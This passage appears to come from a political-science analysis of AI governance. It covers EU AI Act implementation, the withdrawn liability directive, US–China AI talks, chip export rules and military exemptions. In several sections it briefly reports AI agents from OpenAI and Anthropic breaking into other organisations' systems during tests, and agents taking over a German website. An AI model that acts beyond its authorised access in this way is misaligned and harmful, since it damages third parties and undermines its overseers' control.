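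Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes national governments' diplomats as indifferent to the proposed rules, partly because the EU was already revising its product liability law to cover software. The Commission still sent a revised version to the Parliament and the Council in July 2024. In January 2025 Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, set out a timetable for adopting it within about a year, and on February 3 he opened a public consultation.

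On February 11 the Commission put the AI liability directive on its list of proposals to withdraw, because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". US Vice President Vance had attacked European regulation in Paris that day, and *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) linked the two events. The timing is suggestive, but the list contained 37 proposals (Table.Media, *Work program 2025*, 2025), and American pressure over AI can hardly explain most of them. *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) accepts that Vance may have had some influence but notes that the directive was already in trouble.

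The Parliament was divided. Voss called the decision a "strategic mistake". Digital Watch's *EU delays AI liability directive due to stalled negotiations* reported that members of the internal market committee disagreed about whether the directive was needed, although the committee's coordinators voted to keep working on it. The legal affairs committee had not yet taken a position. Kroet (2025) reported in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* that Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the list, said the Commission might keep a proposal if lawmakers promised serious work on it. Neither the offer nor the vote revived the directive.

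Open conflict therefore explains less here than the lack of a supporter in the Council. Someone following only the Parliament in early February would have seen a timetable, a consultation and an energetic sponsor, and could have missed the Council's indifference, which was less newsworthy but had lasted more than two years. The Commission could also act alone, because it can withdraw a proposal before the other institutions adopt it, although they can challenge the withdrawal in court. It can't repeal a law by itself.

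### A code in place of standards

The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, took charge of the codes of practice that France, Germany and Italy had wanted. It organized the drafting of a single code. Independent experts led the work, and about 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups could comment. The Act had set a deadline of May 2, 2025. The Commission published the code on July 10, ten weeks late but before the duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

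The delay is poor evidence of rivalry between agencies. Developers, copyright holders and safety researchers wanted different things from the text, and with that many participants a draft could easily take ten extra weeks without any dispute inside the Commission.

The AI Office's dual role is more revealing, since it both organized the code and enforces the duties the code explains. For most products, the EU relies on outside standards bodies to write the technical details, and companies that follow an official standard are legally presumed to comply. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested such standards for general-purpose models. It pointed companies to the code instead, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service has kept up to date. Following the code brings no such presumption, so the AI Office keeps more discretion to decide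 who has complied. A regulator that wanted to protect its jurisdiction would probably choose this arrangement, but so might one that thought the technology was changing too fast for formal standards.

The office also avoided the serious delays in standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and credit decisions. The Commission asked the standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026.

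### Eight months to move a deadline

Without standards, companies would have had to meet the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026 with little guidance on how. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone and simplify parts of the Act in a "digital omnibus", a law that amends several others at once. It put its changes to data protection and privacy law in a separate proposal, which moved more slowly. The Council agreed on its position on that proposal only in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

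Germany, now under a new government, was again pressing for lighter rules. Its digital ministry wanted a one-year delay and the removal of a required assessment of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, according to MLex's *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act*. Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted to relax the requirements for industrial AI. CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules* reports that the Social Democrats, his coalition partners, wrote to German members of the European Parliament urging them to oppose such changes. The party had lost an argument in Berlin and was looking for allies in the European Parliament, much as Putnam's two-level game would suggest.

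Industrial products also held up the final deal. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that negotiators had expected to agree in late April 2026 but still disagreed over products that EU safety law already covers, such as machines. The delay was short, and by May 13 the Council's representative had promised in writing to accept the agreed text, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

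The Parliament approved the omnibus on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on June 29. The two institutions signed it on July 8 as Regulation 2026/1744. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24 and took effect on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

| Part of the AI Act | Earlier date | Date after the omnibus | Who has to be ready |
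|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged | AI Office |
| Fines for their providers | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged | AI Office |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | Standards bodies and national authorities |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | Standards bodies and national authorities |
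| National test environments for AI | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 | National authorities |
| Ban on "nudifying" tools and AI-made child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 | National authorities |

The final text gave something to several sides. Machinery moved to a separate track under its own safety law, part of what Merz had wanted. Members of the Parliament could point to the new ban as a stricter rule in a law that mostly postponed others. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* also lists new enforcement powers for the AI Office. The bureaucratic-politics model would predict such a package when nobody can pass a law alone.

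The approaching deadline made agreement easier. If the negotiations had failed, the high-risk rules would have applied in August without the standards. Even people who disliked parts of the omnibus had reason to prefer it to that outcome, which fits Tsebelis's point about a worsening status quo. This probably explains why such a divided set of institutions amended a major law in about eight months.

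Opinions differ on how much changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, wanted a deeper revision, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought Brussels had only bought time. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause. These views are compatible, since a postponement keeps the duties in the law but leaves the people they were meant to protect without that protection until the duties apply.

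The table is the strongest evidence that implementing agencies matter in the EU. The rules for general-purpose models depended mainly on one office that wanted the work, and they stayed on schedule. The high-risk rules, which depended on standards bodies and on authorities in 27 countries, slipped by 12 to 16 months. The chair of the Bundestag committee counted about 200 offices that check product safety in Germany alone. *The AI Act in Germany* (Monsees and Fuß, 2026) reports that the country's arrangements still rested on a delicate compromise between central oversight and the powers of its federal states in June 2026.

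This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the missed deadlines may reflect a shortage of time and experts more than any rivalry, since the standards bodies work by consensus and had never written standards for such a law. Second, the high-risk rules affect thousands of European firms, while the strictest model rules affect a handful of developers, most of them American, so a single actor that wanted to protect European industry would also have postponed the high-risk rules.

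### Four months of enforcement

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. The AI Office does this work for the Commission. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also dealt with research, industrial policy and the rest of the Act, so only some worked on the most capable models.

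The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents during the summer were the office's first big test. In October it sent both companies requests for information about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organizations based in the EU. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open before the end of the month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson would say only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

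So far the Commission has kept this commitment in part. Four months after gaining its powers, it had questioned two of the largest developers about serious incidents but had not opened a formal case or fined anyone. Those questions did not require it to test a model, which takes more technical skill than reading a company's answers. By October the US government had reviewed three companies' models under its voluntary order.

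The main obstacle is legal, because the Act exempts research and both sets of break-ins happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that in October lawyers doubted the Act covered the break-ins. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

Part of this problem goes back to the 2023 negotiations. Brantner told the Bundestag committee that leaving research and development out of the Act had been extremely important to her ministry because covering them would have held back innovation. Another member asked how anyone could separate research from regulated use when large technology companies did most AI research. Brantner answered that definitions and court rulings would draw the line, as they did in other fields. Germany was not the only supporter of the exemption,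 so the ministry's part in it may have been small. But the example shows how an agency that gets the wording it wants can limit the agency that implements the law years later, even if it takes no part in enforcement itself.

There is no public sign that any government or Commission department has tried to stop the investigations. If the Commission opens them in the next few months, that will be some evidence that a regulator with clear authority uses it despite political pressure. A decision not to open them would be harder to interpret, because either fear of Washington or honest doubts about the research exemption could explain it.

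### Competitiveness, companies and Washington

Worry about competitiveness is the strongest alternative explanation. France, Germany and Italy wanted lighter rules for models in 2023, the Commission dropped the liability directive in 2025, and the omnibus eased the high-risk rules in 2026. In each case, at least some of those involved argued that Europe was overburdening its own companies. The Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules* (2026) presents simpler law as a way to strengthen the EU's long-term competitiveness. A unitary-actor model that included this worry would have predicted the direction of all three changes without information about ministries or committees.

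It would have done less well on the details. Worry about competitiveness doesn't explain why negotiators moved machinery to a separate track but kept other industrial products in the Act, or why the same law that gave companies relief also added a ban. Knowing what Merz and the Parliament wanted would have helped with both.

Industry lobbying is hard to separate from government positions. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* describes how President Emmanuel Macron openly campaigned for exemptions that would help Mistral, a French developer of open models, while large American companies also lobbied. Macron's campaign is also the clearest sign of a leader shaping a national position, although he still needed other governments to agree. German officials named GPT-4 and Gemini, both American, as the models above the threshold for the strictest duties. That result suited Mistral better than it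 suited OpenAI or Google, so lobbying seems to have worked best for companies with government support.

American pressure explains the least. It may have affected when the Commission gave up on the liability directive. But if Washington had been able to dictate changes to the AI Act, the rules for general-purpose models would have been the obvious target, because most of the leading developers are American. The omnibus left those rules and their fines on schedule.

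### A law compared with an order

Trump needed only a signature to end Biden's AI order, while the EU needed 250 days to postpone part of the AI Act and left the rest in force. The veto-player argument predicts this difference. But the comparison somewhat overstates how well a law protects a policy, because no European leader with power like Trump's had promised to repeal the Act, and the American institute for testing models survived without any law to protect it.

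The liability directive shows that this protection begins only when a law passes. Before then, any one of the many veto players can stop a commitment. Rivalry among institutions should therefore make new EU commitments less likely and existing ones, good or bad, more durable.

A binding law also makes delay more visible. An American agency can often miss a deadline in an executive order without announcing it. The EU's high-risk rules would have applied to companies on a fixed date whether or not the authorities were ready, so the EU had to pass a new law to postpone them. A count of announced postponements would therefore make the EU look less reliable than a government that neglects its promises without announcing it.

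The EU may well postpone the high-risk rules again, since most of the standards were still unfinished in October 2026 and the next deadline is December 2, 2027. The Commission would have to propose a second postponement, probably by spring 2027 if it took as long to pass as the first. Forecasters could look for earlier signs in the standards bodies' progress and in how many countries have staffed their authorities.

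## Do agency divisions explain the US–China AI talks?

The United States and China can make commitments to each other whenever their leaders meet, whereas an EU law needs votes in two institutions. They have done so several times since 2024. Divisions among agencies seem to have had little effect on whether the leaders reached these agreements, but more effect on who ran the talks and what they covered. The effect of these divisions between summits is harder to judge because the first talks had no follow-up for more than two years and the current talks began only in September 2026.

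### What both governments confirm

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and officials from both countries held the talks in Geneva in May 2024. Afterwards, the White House said its delegation had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society still described this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It required little change from the United States, which had adopted a similar policy in 2022.

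Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. Their trade negotiators discussed AI in New York on September 20, and Xi made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. China's list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI dialogue, another exchange in November and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the American fact sheet matches it on all three points. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments also said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

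| Meeting | What both governments confirm | What only one side has said |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials discussed the risks of AI | Each side described its own complaints about the other |
| Lima, November 16, 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing important |
| Beijing, May 2026 | At first, nothing about AI | China announced a new AI dialogue |
| Washington, September 23–25, 2026 | A dialogue, a further exchange by November and a channel for incidents | The White House said both sides would call AI "super intelligence", but China's text calls it AI |
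| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | A general aim of keeping AI under human control | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions |

The Shenzhen statement is the most ambitious and the least certain. Trump and Xi met for about an hour during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same interview he described the agreement as covering only major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The difference is large, because armed forces make thousands of minor decisions for every major one.

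China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions, and it presents the remark as Xi's own view, not an agreement. A careful forecaster would therefore record a claim by an American official and wait before counting it as a commitment by both states. The roles were reversed with the dialogue, which China announced in May and the White House confirmed in September. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be an obvious occasion to confirm the Shenzhen statement.

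### From diplomats to trade negotiators

Both governments sent very different people to the Geneva talks in 2024 and the New York talks in 2026. Sheehan lists the agencies at Geneva, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names the leading negotiators in New York.

| | Geneva, May 2024 | New York, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US lead | A National Security Council director and the State Department's acting technology envoy | Treasury Secretary Bessent |
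| Others on the US side | Commerce | US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer |
| Chinese lead | The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania | Vice premier He Lifeng |
| Others on the Chinese side | The science and industry ministries, the economic planners, the internet regulator and the Party's foreign affairs commission | Not named |
| Setting | Separate talks on AI | The eighth round of trade talks |

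The list for New York is probably incomplete, since official accounts often name only the most senior people. But the State Department, which negotiates agreements, clearly lost the lead to the Treasury, which had little history with AI. The lead changed because the dialogue grew out of Bessent's trade negotiations. Sheehan reports that China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, had discussed the dialogue with Bessent before the May summit.

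China's choice was less certain beforehand. Three weeks before the Washington summit, Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that He might lead the Chinese side, or that Beijing might send Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates its technology policy and ranks higher. Ding would have suited the subject better, but Beijing chose He, who was the better match for Bessent. This suggests that the choice of American lead influenced which Chinese officials took part, although China may also have wanted to keep AI close to its trade agenda.

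The choice of lead probably affected the content of the talks. One of Chen's sources said the Americans wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had suggested asking AI companies in both countries to police themselves and share information. Bessent had been worrying about cyberattacks on banks since April, and self-policing was close to what Trump's officials were considering at home. The Americans also wanted to complain that Chinese companies had trained models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. Foreign ministries or arms controllers might have focused more on weapons.

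Having the Treasury lead the US side helps with follow-through in some ways, because Bessent can reach the president and trade negotiators already meet regularly. China's commerce ministry called the New York discussion the first AI dialogue under the "economic and trade consultation mechanism" and promised to follow up through that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). AI is therefore on the agenda of talks that both governments want to continue for other reasons.

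But the same link could expose the AI talks to trade disputes. The current trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, and if it collapses, the AI dialogue could lose both its negotiators and its schedule. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends instead that technical experts from both governments meet often to share information and research. Neither side would have to give something up in return for the other's cooperation, and any talks on export controls would be separate.

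Bessent and He also lack direct control over the officials who would have to do the work. Asia Society expected Bessent's small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that would want to take part. He Lifeng once led China's economic planning commission, and one of his allies runs it now. But the internet regulator, which would be the natural partner for talks on testing models, reports to Xi's chief of staff.

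Early evidence shows more follow-through on trade than on AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the new US–China Board of Trade met by video on November 13 and was preparing a working group on agriculture. It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held its own session in November or whether the two governments counted the Shenzhen meeting as the promised exchange. Both delegations are used to negotiating farm tariffs, so they may have found it easier to start there.

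Putnam's two-level game suggests another reason it matters that Bessent had the job. He had pressed for more review of frontier models at home and got only part of what he wanted. The Chinese side, according to a researcher quoted by Chen, worried that the United States did not regulate its most advanced models enough. Bessent and Beijing therefore wanted similar things on this point. On November 10, he said he expected the two governments to exchange "best practices" for testing models before release. He could in principle use such an exchange to strengthen his case in Washington, but nothing public shows that he has tried. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

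### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society argues that distrust is only one obstacle to the dialogue. It lists five things a government needs to reach and carry out agreements on frontier models: the ability to test the models, the authority to judge national security risks, an understanding of the effects on industry, diplomatic coordination, and access to the top leader. It concludes that no agency in either country has all five. The result is the expertise-authority gap, in which the agencies with power over AI models are not the ones that can evaluate them.

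In Washington, the gap makes it hard to choose a delegation. The National Security Agency has the influence, but a spy agency is an awkward choice for a first meeting with China. Commerce's testing center, which has the expertise, would be a difficult diplomatic partner because Beijing may see its published assessments of Chinese models as political.

China has a similar gap, but its institutions don't match the American ones. Its closest counterpart to the American testing center is CnAISDA, which leaves testing to its member organizations. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist. China's technical institutes also don't appear to have the links to security agencies needed to test models under classified conditions. It is therefore not obvious whom China would send to talks with American testers.

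Asia Society's analysts think this explains why political will may not lead to cooperation. A leader can order officials to talk, but the talks will stall unless someone in each government can define a dangerous capability, measure it and persuade other agencies to act on the result. They expected the process to take at least one or two years and to produce several narrow arrangements instead of a single treaty.

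The argument fits some commitments better than others. A statement that humans should control nuclear weapons requires almost no knowledge of AI models, so the knowledge gap should not prevent leaders from making one. An exchange on testing methods requires much more, so it should stall first if the argument is right. A channel for reporting incidents falls between the two, because each government has to recognize a serious incident before it can report one.

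The choice of topics is also a test of whether agency divisions explain the talks. The analysts thought that AI help with biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would be the easiest subject for technical exchange, since neither government wants others to get such help. They considered cyber operations particularly sensitive because of revelations that China had targeted critical infrastructure in the United States and long-standing American worries about Chinese theft of intellectual property. The Americans nevertheless put cyberattacks at the center of their proposed agenda. That may have been a mistake, and a cabinet secretary worried about banks would be more likely to make it than an agency that tests for weapons risks.

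People outside government may have partly filled the gap. Chen reports that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. Private citizens can help start talks, but they can't commit a government to anything or run an alert system for it.

The gap could exist without any rivalry, so it fits Allison's organizational process model better than the bureaucratic-politics model. If the dialogue fails for lack of testers, that would be a reason to study agencies, but not necessarily their rivalries.

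### A chip rule on the day of the summit

The clearest rivalry around the Shenzhen meeting concerned computer chips. The United States restricts sales of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent computing power from foreign data centers that had these chips. One company under suspicion, Singapore-based Megaspeed, denied exporting chips illegally.

On November 12, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after The New York Times reported on his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence reportedly suspected of spying for China. China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations groundless. The next day, Bessent publicly blamed Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Megaspeed. He said that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted to act for months, but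 that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*).

Two days later, the White House got its way when the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's own export control office, announced a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through foreign data centers. The bureau's release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its publication. A former Biden official quoted in *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) said the wording suggested Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line".

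The rule requires a license for data centers that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licenses for many exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the effective date as November 19, which was the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

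Bessent was responsible for the dialogue with China but also pressed for the tougher rule. Lutnick, whose department was in charge of export controls, reportedly resisted it because he feared a trade war. A forecaster who predicted their positions from their departmental roles, expecting Bessent to ask for restraint and Lutnick to ignore him, could have got both men wrong. Their rivalry also dates back to late 2024, when both wanted to be treasury secretary, so part of it has little to do with their departments.

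Trump's position was unclear. According to Waldvogel and colleagues, he had earlier told Lutnick to pursue restrictions on Nvidia's chips. If so, Commerce delayed a policy that the president and most other agencies supported, which would be good evidence of an implementing agency's power. But hours after the rule came out, Trump said he understood "both sides" and warned of a possible "blow-up with China". Perhaps Lutnick had judged correctly that the president was not determined to act. Even Bessent described Trump's limit inconsistently. On November 13, he said China should receive nothing better than Nvidia's H100 chip, but a week later he said it could buy the more advanced H200 with a license.

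The dispute doesn't seem to have damaged the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent and Lutnick flew to Asia on the same plane, the leaders met as planned, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety. Afterwards, Bessent played down the disagreement and said the proper restrictions were in place (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). China may have cared little about the rule. A Brookings researcher thought the more influential parts of the Chinese government already wanted to stop depending on Nvidia. Still, the leaders might have agreed on more without the rule.

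The rivalry may do more damage later. Commerce employs the government's main civilian testers of frontier models, and it managed the reviews under Trump's June order. If Bessent wants to exchange testing methods with China, he will need experts from the department he has just criticized on television. Commerce could send junior staff, argue over what they may share or take a long time to approve each meeting. Nobody has reported any of this, but outsiders could check the prediction against a delegation list.

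### Did the leaders decide?

Every one of these commitments came from or followed a meeting between the American president and Xi. Agencies in Washington were fighting over model reviews and chips, while those in Beijing shared responsibility with no agency clearly in charge. The leaders still reached an agreement, so the leader-dominance model best predicts whether the two states would make a commitment.

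The evidence is weaker than it looks, because leaders announce agreements at summits even when officials have worked them out beforehand. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet from May, said that Xi would visit Washington in the fall, which gave officials on both sides a deadline. Chinese officials repeatedly told the Americans that the AI talks were important and saw them as a major result for the summit, and Bessent worked on the incident channel the weekend before Xi arrived. Trump and Xi may have approved a text that their negotiators had largely settled.

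There is also no sign that any agency opposed a dialogue. American officials disagreed about who should test models at home and how to treat Chinese buyers of chips, but a channel for warnings didn't require any of them to give anything up. The bureaucratic-politics model would also predict an agreement under those conditions, so the talks aren't evidence that a leader overruled his agencies.

The unitary-actor model explains the content of the talks surprisingly well. In May, the two governments agreed to a general dialogue. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. By September, Chinese firms had released what they described as rivals to Anthropic's Mythos, so the American lead looked smaller. After the break-ins, the governments added a channel for incidents, as two states worried about accidents might be expected to do. They accepted no limits on their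 own models, as one would also expect when neither can verify what the other does.

Knowing about the agencies would have helped a forecaster mainly with details. Someone who knew that Bessent ran trade policy with China could have predicted that AI would become part of the trade talks. Reporters who described a separate AI dialogue in early September were less accurate, although their sources had warned that the plans might change.

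### Why did nothing follow Geneva?

According to Asia Society, one reason the Geneva talks ended is that neither government gave the work to an institution with both technical ability and authority over frontier models. Generalists from the State Department and the White House ran the American side. When Biden left office, no such institution had a reason to keep the channel open, and the State Department's technology envoy was gone too.

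The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The US Commerce Department took part in Geneva, and China sent its internet regulator and its science and industry ministries. Technical agencies therefore attended, though their best experts may not have. The 2026 talks are also led by an agency with little technical ability, yet they have at least reached a second leaders' meeting.

Trump's election is the simplest alternative explanation for the lack of a second round. He replaced the officials who had run the talks and revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day. But the change of president can't explain why officials held no second round in the eight months between the Geneva meeting and his inauguration. That gap may not need much explanation, however, because the two governments had taken six months to arrange the first meeting, and Biden and Xi produced the Lima statement before the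 end of the year.

The other alternative explanation is distrust. Each side used the Geneva meeting partly to complain about the other, and perhaps neither thought a second one worthwhile. Distrust can't be the whole reason, since the talks resumed in 2026 despite plenty of it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks, despite a growing number of incidents. On a unitary-actor account, the growing danger eventually outweighed the distrust.

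American and Chinese officers also meet under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 to discuss how to avoid accidents at sea and in the air. These talks continued under Trump, with a working meeting in Shanghai in April 2025, less than three months after he took office. The AI talks did not continue, although Trump, Xi and the level of distrust were the same for both. In each country, it was clear which organization was responsible for the maritime talks, and preventing collisions was part of that organization's normal work.

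Godek and Elmgren argue in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that US–China dialogues on shared risks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. They take such dialogues as a model for AI. The Geneva talks had a broad subject and no regular schedule. But even well-designed talks can be interrupted. China suspended meetings under the maritime agreement in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and resumed them only in 2024. American and Chinese ships also encounter each other often, which reminds both navies why they need to talk, whereas AI incidents between the two countries have so far been rarer.

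The lapse after Geneva only slightly supports the agency account of whether commitments are kept, because it was almost as likely under the other explanations. Suppose a forecaster initially thinks the two kinds of explanation are equally likely. If the talks had an 80 percent chance of lapsing when weak agency support is the main problem, and a 70 percent chance when politics is, the lapse should raise the forecaster's confidence in the agency account from 50 percent to about 53 percent (0.8/1.5). The maritime comparison adds a little more support.

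The current talks could provide better evidence, but they have not yet produced much more than the earlier ones. A year after Biden and Xi first agreed to talk about AI, their officials had met once and the two leaders had issued one statement. Seven months after the Beijing summit, Trump and Xi have one confirmed discussion among officials, an agreement to build a channel, and a statement on military decisions that only one side has described.

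### What is known about the alert channel

Both governments say they have agreed to establish the channel. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. Little else is public. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was unclear from official statements who would staff the channel, what kind of incident would justify an alert, how much each government would have to reveal, and what would happen after an alert. Some of these rules may exist but be secret.

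The threshold for reporting incidents could make a large difference. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company, and a group of agents had earlier taken over a German website. Neither attack is known to have had a Chinese target, so the United States could have stayed silent about both if the rule covered only incidents that threaten the other country. A rule covering any serious loss of control over an advanced model would have required it to report at least the first. China would have reason to prefer this broader rule while most known incidents involve American models, and American companies would have reason to dislike it.

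Staffing the channel again raises the problem of expertise and authority. Before one government can warn the other about an AI incident, a company has to notice it and tell its own government, someone there has to judge how serious it is, and an official with enough authority has to decide to send the warning. In Washington, those decisions could fall to Commerce, the intelligence agencies and the Treasury, which have spent much of 2026 competing with one another. In Beijing, the internet regulator might learn of an incident first, while the vice premier who negotiated the channel belongs to a different chain of command. A warning about a cyberattack could arrive too late to help if it has to pass through several offices that don't trust each other.

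Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone." The agreement that created the hotline between Washington and Moscow, signed on June 20, 1963, had an annex that specified the telegraph circuits and the equipment at each end. The line began working on August 30, 71 days later. By December 5, 2026, 71 days after Xi's visit to Washington ended, the public still did not know which office in either capital would receive a warning.

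## Why do commitments so often leave out the armed forces?

Most of the laws, tests and registries that governments have adopted for AI apply to companies and civilian offices, not to the armed forces. This fits the bureaucratic-politics model, which predicts that an agency able to block a commitment will be exempted from it, as in the earlier example of a testing rule.

The unitary-actor model also predicts military exemptions, because a state that fears its rivals won't restrict its own armed forces when it can't check what theirs are doing. To distinguish this model from the agency-rivalry model, researchers need to know who asked for the exemption, whether it covers work that no foreign rival cares about, and whether foreign and defense ministries took different sides.

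### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. Negotiators settled this wording in the final stages of their talks, according to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, but the Commission's first draft, in April 2021, already left out systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. No defense ministry therefore had to fight for the military exclusion in public. The Commission may have expected governments to insist on it or thought it had no authority over armies.

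The EU AI Act's official reasons for excluding the military are legal. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. It also cites the treaty's separate chapter on defense, where governments normally decide unanimously. ECNL (2022), a European group that works on civil society law, notes that Slovenia gave a rationale for the exclusion in a compromise text it drafted while chairing the Council.

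Something similar happened at the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU. EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023) reported that the Council's negotiators were considering the same exclusions for their AI treaty in September 2023. The final treaty leaves out national defense, which the organization's 1949 founding statute had already excluded from its work. In both organizations, rules much older than the AI negotiations did much to decide the outcome. Governments had written those rules partly to keep control of their armies, so the legal explanation may only mean that the bargain was made several decades earlier.

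The history of the national security exclusion is better documented. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on leaked minutes of meetings between the member states' ambassadors. On November 18, 2022, the French representative said that the exclusion of security and defense "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. Together, the nine countries have more than 40 percent of the EU's population, enough to block a law in the Council.

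The Council's negotiating position included the exemptions because several member states had asked for them, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. In the last negotiating session in December 2023, the Council again seemed to have the advantage on security, and Agence Europe noted that the military exemption extended to outside contractors. A source in the Parliament told Maggiore and her colleagues that this had been one of the toughest battles and that the Parliament had lost it.

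This fits the prediction, since governments that could block the law got their exemption. But France objected to a text that would have let only the military carry out surveillance in public spaces. It wanted the same freedom for any authority acting on national security grounds, which would mostly help police, border forces and intelligence services rather than the army. Surveillance of a demonstration in Paris gives no advantage to a foreign army, so fear of foreign rivals is a poor explanation for this part of the exemption.

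Fear of terrorism might be a better explanation, and the French government could have had that fear even without internal disagreements. The minutes record what each government wanted but not which of its ministries had asked for it, so they are good evidence of bargaining among states but only indirect evidence of bargaining among agencies.

A researcher quoted by Maggiore and colleagues pointed to rulings from 2020 and 2022 in which the EU's highest court held that private companies remain subject to EU law even when they work on national security. If that reading is right, governments obtained a broader exemption than the treaties required, since it covers every type of operator.

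### Limits the Pentagon wrote for itself

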